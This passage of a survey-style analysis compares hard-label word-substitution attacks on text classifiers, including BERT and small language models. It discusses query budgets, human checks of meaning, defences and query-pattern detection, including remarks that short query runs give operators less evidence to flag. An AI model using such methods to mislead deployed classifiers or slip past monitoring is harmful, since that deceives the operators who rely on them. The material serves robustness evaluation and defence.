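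The contrast is even greater on Yelp reviews. With 100 queries each, none of the eight attacks Liang and colleagues tested had a success rate above 9.7% against BERT. BERT labels 96.5% of the unaltered reviews correctly, so it would keep at least 87% accuracy. Random initialisation, with no cap and no query limit, reduces its accuracy to 5.2%. The query limit probably explains only part of this difference, because Guo and colleagues found misclassified versions of 97% of Yelp reviews within 200 queries.

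Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search and changed only its limits. Under the strict limits, the attack succeeded on 10.6% of MR reviews. Removing only the limit on word similarity raised the rate to 52.9%, removing only the limit on sentence similarity raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 11.6%. The minimum similarity between a word and its replacement therefore matters most, but many hard-label papers don't report it.

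Different limits can also reverse a ranking. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than that of GeneticAttack, an earlier score-based attack, but only because TextFooler's limits were looser. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same limits, GeneticAttack succeeded more often, with 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict limits and 95.0% against 91.1% under the usual ones. However, it used more than 40 times as many queries.

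### Which queries count

Unlike Guo and colleagues, Ye, Miao and colleagues don't specify whether their budget includes the queries for initialisation.

Whether initialisation queries count towards the budget matters little for large budgets and a lot for small ones. Suppose initialisation takes 59 queries on a 152-word Yelp review, as estimated earlier. With a budget of 1,000, not counting them gives the attacker 6% more queries for improving the text (1,000 instead of 941). With a budget of 200, the attacker gets 42% more (200 instead of 141).

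If two attacks share the same initialisation, both get the same number of uncounted queries, but they are then compared at a larger budget than the stated one. That can change the winner, because the ranking of TextHoaxer and LeapAttack depends on the budget. The problem is worse when one attack starts from the original text, as PivotAttack does. With a nominal budget of 100 for the same review, an attack with free initialisation would use 159 queries and PivotAttack 100.

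Counting initialisation queries towards the budget causes a different problem, because the averages at different budgets then cover different texts. Against BERT on long film reviews (IMDB), Guo and colleagues found a starting text for 87.3% of reviews with 400 queries and for 93.3% with 1,000. The added reviews are presumably harder to attack and raise the average perturbation rate at 1,000 queries, so the published averages understate how much the extra queries help. Averaging only over reviews that were successfully attacked at every budget would avoid this.

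### Whether people still give the original label

If people still give an altered text its original label, the classifier has made a real mistake, even if the wording is clumsy. In the labelling test by Liu and colleagues, volunteers gave the original label to between 82.6% and 87.4% of the MR reviews altered to mislead BERT, depending on the attack, and to between 84.4% and 88.6% of the IMDB reviews. HLBB had the lowest percentage on both datasets and HQA-Attack the highest.

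Guo and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 queries per MR review and 700 per IMDB review. On MR, volunteers gave the original label to only 62.8% of HLBB's texts and 70.4% of LBA's, with the other attacks in between. On IMDB, the figure was 64.4% for HLBB and between 86.9% and 90.6% for the rest.

TextHoaxer's MR texts scored 84.8% in one test and 66.0% in the other. The smaller budget may explain the gap, since TextHoaxer changes more words when it has fewer queries. Neither paper reports how accurately the volunteers labelled the original reviews, so the attacks may not have caused all of the labelling errors. With 50 texts per attack, each score has a standard error of roughly 4 to 7 points, which is larger than most of the differences between attacks.

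Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label the texts that each attack produced against BERT at the smallest budget. They then asked the model whether it fully understood each text. The ranges cover five attacks.

| Dataset | Original label, unaltered texts | Original label, altered texts | Altered texts "fully understood" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.5% | 60.6% to 66.2% | 28% to 38% |
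| AG (news) | 89.4% | 73.2% to 87.4% | 10% to 16% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 92.0% to 94.7% | 16% to 32% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 61.0% to 91.9% | 32% to 68% |

On MR, even the best attack lowers GPT-4o's agreement with the original label from 91.5% to 66.2%. If each altered review either kept its sentiment or had it reversed, this drop would mean that about 30% were reversed. If the damaged reviews had instead become so unclear that GPT-4o was guessing between two labels, about 61% would have lost their sentiment.

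Another possibility is that the swaps misled GPT-4o too. Guo and colleagues successfully attack a model they call GPT-4o in the same paper, so its labels are not a reliable check on meaning. But the volunteers scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o on MR, even though the volunteers saw texts produced with a larger budget. This suggests many of these reviews really had lost their sentiment.

In *TextHoaxer*, Ye, Miao and colleagues had people judge similarity instead of labels, ranking six attacks' versions of 20 texts from four datasets. TextHoaxer and HLBB tied at an average rank of 3.39, and the worst attack averaged 3.67. Random ranking would give every attack an average of 3.5, so the test barely distinguishes any of them. By contrast, the encoder's similarity scores on MR range from 56.7% for TextFooler to 67.3% for TextHoaxer. Readers may therefore not notice a gain of several points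 in semantic similarity. A ranking also can't show whether even the best version preserves the meaning.

### Whether the substitutions preserve meaning

Critics of synonym attacks apply a stricter test, requiring each replacement to mean the same as the original word. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers rate single substitutions made by four score-based attacks. The workers saw each changed word in a short stretch of text and rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning. TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its substitutions averaged above 5 ("somewhat agree").

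They then estimated how many whole texts would pass if every substitution in a text had to be valid:

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the chance that one substitution is valid. With q = 0.24, the chance that every substitution in a text is valid is 24% for one change, 6% for two, and about 1% for three. Across the attacks, Hauser and colleagues concluded that 96% to 99% of successes don't preserve meaning.

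The formula treats substitutions as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too generous, because readers tend to be less tolerant of a text with several changes. But the rule is also strict, since one doubtful word disqualifies a text even if its label is still obvious. That is why 96% of TextFooler's successes can fail even though volunteers give most hard-label texts their original label. The hard-label attacks haven't been tested word by word in this way, although they also choose from about 50 counter-fitted neighbours per word.

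Other checks also find that word substitutions often damage the text. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* finds that four common ways of generating replacements all produce many words that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. Morris and colleagues found that half of TextFooler's texts had more grammatical errors than the originals. In one example, "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick". In *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewording texts, a language model judged that word-level changes kept the meaning in 74% of cases, compared with 100% for formatting changes.

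*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports the lowest figure. Human judges decided that only 7% of the attack's texts preserved the meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical, even though the automatic scores were good. BeamAttack deletes words and uses a language model to suggest replacements that fit the context, so this result doesn't apply directly to attacks that use counter-fitted neighbours. Almost all the judged texts were also aimed at an adversarially trained classifier, which may have required more drastic changes.

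Two studies are more favourable to synonym attacks. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators gave the same sentiment before and after a synonym swap for 85% of the original texts, and for 71% of nearby texts on which the swap misled the classifier. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review scientific papers. Human readers found the synonym substitutions hard to locate even when they knew the paper contained some. This suggests that the changes are inconspicuous, but a reader can overlook a word that changes the meaning.

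How much text quality matters depends on the purpose of the test. Liu and colleagues accept that a real attacker may not care whether a text looks natural, but argue that quality is essential for evaluating a classifier or producing training data. A study of spam filtering could reasonably accept texts that a study of language understanding should reject, so their success rates would not be comparable.

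### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds misleading examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. Ye, Chen and colleagues attacked classifiers trained with HotFlip, a method that uses the classifier's gradients to create such examples. Each cell gives the ordinary classifier's score first and the HotFlip-trained classifier's score second.

| Classifier and dataset | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed by LeapAttack |
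|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, news | 90.4% / 92.4% | 1.4% / 6.1% | 9.0% / 6.8% |
| Recurrent network, news | 90.2% / 94.3% | 5.7% / 7.3% | 11.2% / 7.1% |
| Convolutional network, IMDB | 87.8% / 87.2% | 0.0% / 6.3% | 2.9% / 3.9% |
| Recurrent network, IMDB | 89.3% / 89.3% | 0.3% / 10.3% | 2.7% / 2.6% |

Accuracy after attack was only 2 to 10 points higher for the trained classifiers than for the ordinary ones. On news, successful attacks needed to change fewer words in the trained classifiers' inputs, so by that measure these classifiers were easier to mislead. The two groups' accuracy on unaltered news also differed by 2 to 4 points, and other differences in training may have contributed to the result.

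BERT benefited more from defences in the tests by Liu and colleagues. HotFlip training raised its accuracy on attacked news texts from 2.8% to 21.7%, and the defences SHIELD and DNE raised it to between 12% and 19%. But when HQA-Attack succeeded, it still changed only about 10% of the words, compared with 11% without a defence. The defences protected some texts but did little to make successful attacks easier to notice.

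Morris and colleagues retrained BERT on MR reviews altered by TextFooler, using 7,382 examples from the usual version and 825 from the strict one. Neither set significantly changed the model's robustness.

All the accuracies after attack in the two hard-label papers come from random initialisation with no quality threshold. A defence scores well on this measure only if the classifier keeps its original label on heavily altered texts, including texts whose correct label has changed. A fairer test would measure how often a defended classifier errs on altered texts that people still give the original label.

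### Averaging over random substitutions

Hauser and colleagues reduced success rates much further with a two-part defence. During training, they replaced important words with random neighbours, favouring more distant ones. When the classifier was in use, they made eight copies of each incoming text, randomly replaced 40% of the eligible words in each copy, and added up the classifier's scores for the copies. A carefully chosen replacement is unlikely to remain in most copies, so its effect tends to disappear.

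Training alone cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT on news from 85.0% to 52.4%, and both parts cut it to 3.9%. On Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words, the rate fell from 90.5% to 29.8% with training alone and to 4.4% with both parts. Accuracy on unaltered texts dropped by only about 0.7 points.

The defence requires eight classifier runs per text and assumes that the attacker's replacements are at least as similar to the originals as the defender's. Hauser and colleagues describe the averaging as reverting attacks, which suggests they applied it to texts that had already misled the classifier. If so, the 3.9% doesn't show how the complete defence would perform against an attacker who can query it.

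### Certified robustness

No attack can prove a classifier robust, because a failed search may have missed a combination of substitutions that works. Certification aims to prove that no allowed combination changes the label. Interval bound propagation, one such technique, bounds the values that the substitutions can produce at each layer of the network. The text is certified if the lower bound on the original label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score.

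Suppose, for example, that a simple classifier adds up one score per word and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. "Wonderful" contributes 2.0, and its lowest-scoring candidate contributes 0.9. "Weird" contributes −0.3, and its lowest-scoring candidate contributes −0.6. If the other words can't change and contribute nothing, the lowest possible total is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. No combination of candidates can therefore change the label, and the defender can establish this by looking at each candidate only once.

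In a deep network, the ranges widen from layer to layer because the calculation ignores many of the dependencies between values. The defender may then fail to certify a text whose predicted label no attack could change. Hauser and colleagues noted in 2021 that these methods did not yet scale to large models and datasets. The value of a certificate also depends on its candidate sets. If they include words that reverse the meaning, a classifier can be certified only if it ignores the difference. The certificate also offers no protection against common synonyms missing from the sets.

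### Watching for similar queries

A service operator can also look for the attack itself. During the restoring step on a 152-word review, successive queries can differ by a single word, sharing more than 99% of their text. Guo and colleagues mention the risk of detection but don't measure how many queries a detector would need.

An operator who compares each text with recent ones from the same account could flag a long run of near-duplicates. This doesn't make the classifier more accurate on those texts, and it can cause false alarms, for example when a customer resubmits a draft after each edit. Attacks that use 50 or 100 queries instead of thousands also leave the operator with less evidence, and an alarm that reacts to such short runs would presumably flag more legitimate users.

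### Language models as classifiers

Liang and colleagues also attacked two small language models, Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion). On Yahoo questions, PivotAttack's success rate was 93.5% against a Qwen2.5 model that had not been fine-tuned and 39.7% against BERT. But Qwen2.5 classified only 23.7% of the unaltered questions correctly, choosing from ten categories, while BERT classified 79.1% correctly. If the success rates cover only questions that the model first labelled correctly, the attack caused about 22 new errors per 100 questions for Qwen2.5 and 31 for BERT.

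The rates may also include texts that the model got wrong before the attack. In all 40 pairings of classifier and dataset, every attack's success rate is higher than the classifier's error rate on unaltered texts. Against Gemma 3 on Yelp, PivotAttack also changed an average of only 0.6% of the words, less than one word in an average-length review. If the rates do include initial errors, the attack caused about 17 new errors per 100 questions for Qwen2.5 and 19 for BERT. Whether or not they do, the 93.5% mostly reflects how poorly Qwen2.5 does this task.

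Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on Yelp from 89.0% to 98.3% and lowered PivotAttack's success rate from 16.1% to 3.9%, below the 9.7% for BERT. On MR, the success rate fell from 44.1% to 32.1%, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If these rates include the model's initial errors, the attack made about 30% of its correct answers wrong both before and after fine-tuning.

Guo and colleagues attacked LLaMA 2, Vicuna and a model they call GPT-4o, although the version name they give belongs to a text-to-speech model. With 50 queries on MR, they found misclassified versions of about 72% of reviews for GPT-4o, compared with about 90% for LLaMA 2 and BERT. With 200 queries on Yelp, they did so for about half of the reviews for GPT-4o and 97% for BERT. LBA also had to change 22.3% of the words in a Yelp review, or about 34 words, to change GPT-4o's label, compared with 8.2% for BERT.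 GPT-4o was therefore harder to attack in these tests, but changing that many words may have altered the meaning of some reviews, so some of its new labels may have been correct.

None of these language models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the results don't show how robust current models are. If a stronger model were tested, it would also matter more which altered texts are considered acceptable. Replacing a word with one of its 50 neighbours sometimes changes the meaning, so even a perfect reader would give some altered texts a new label. Those texts would count as successes for an attack that accepts any changed label.
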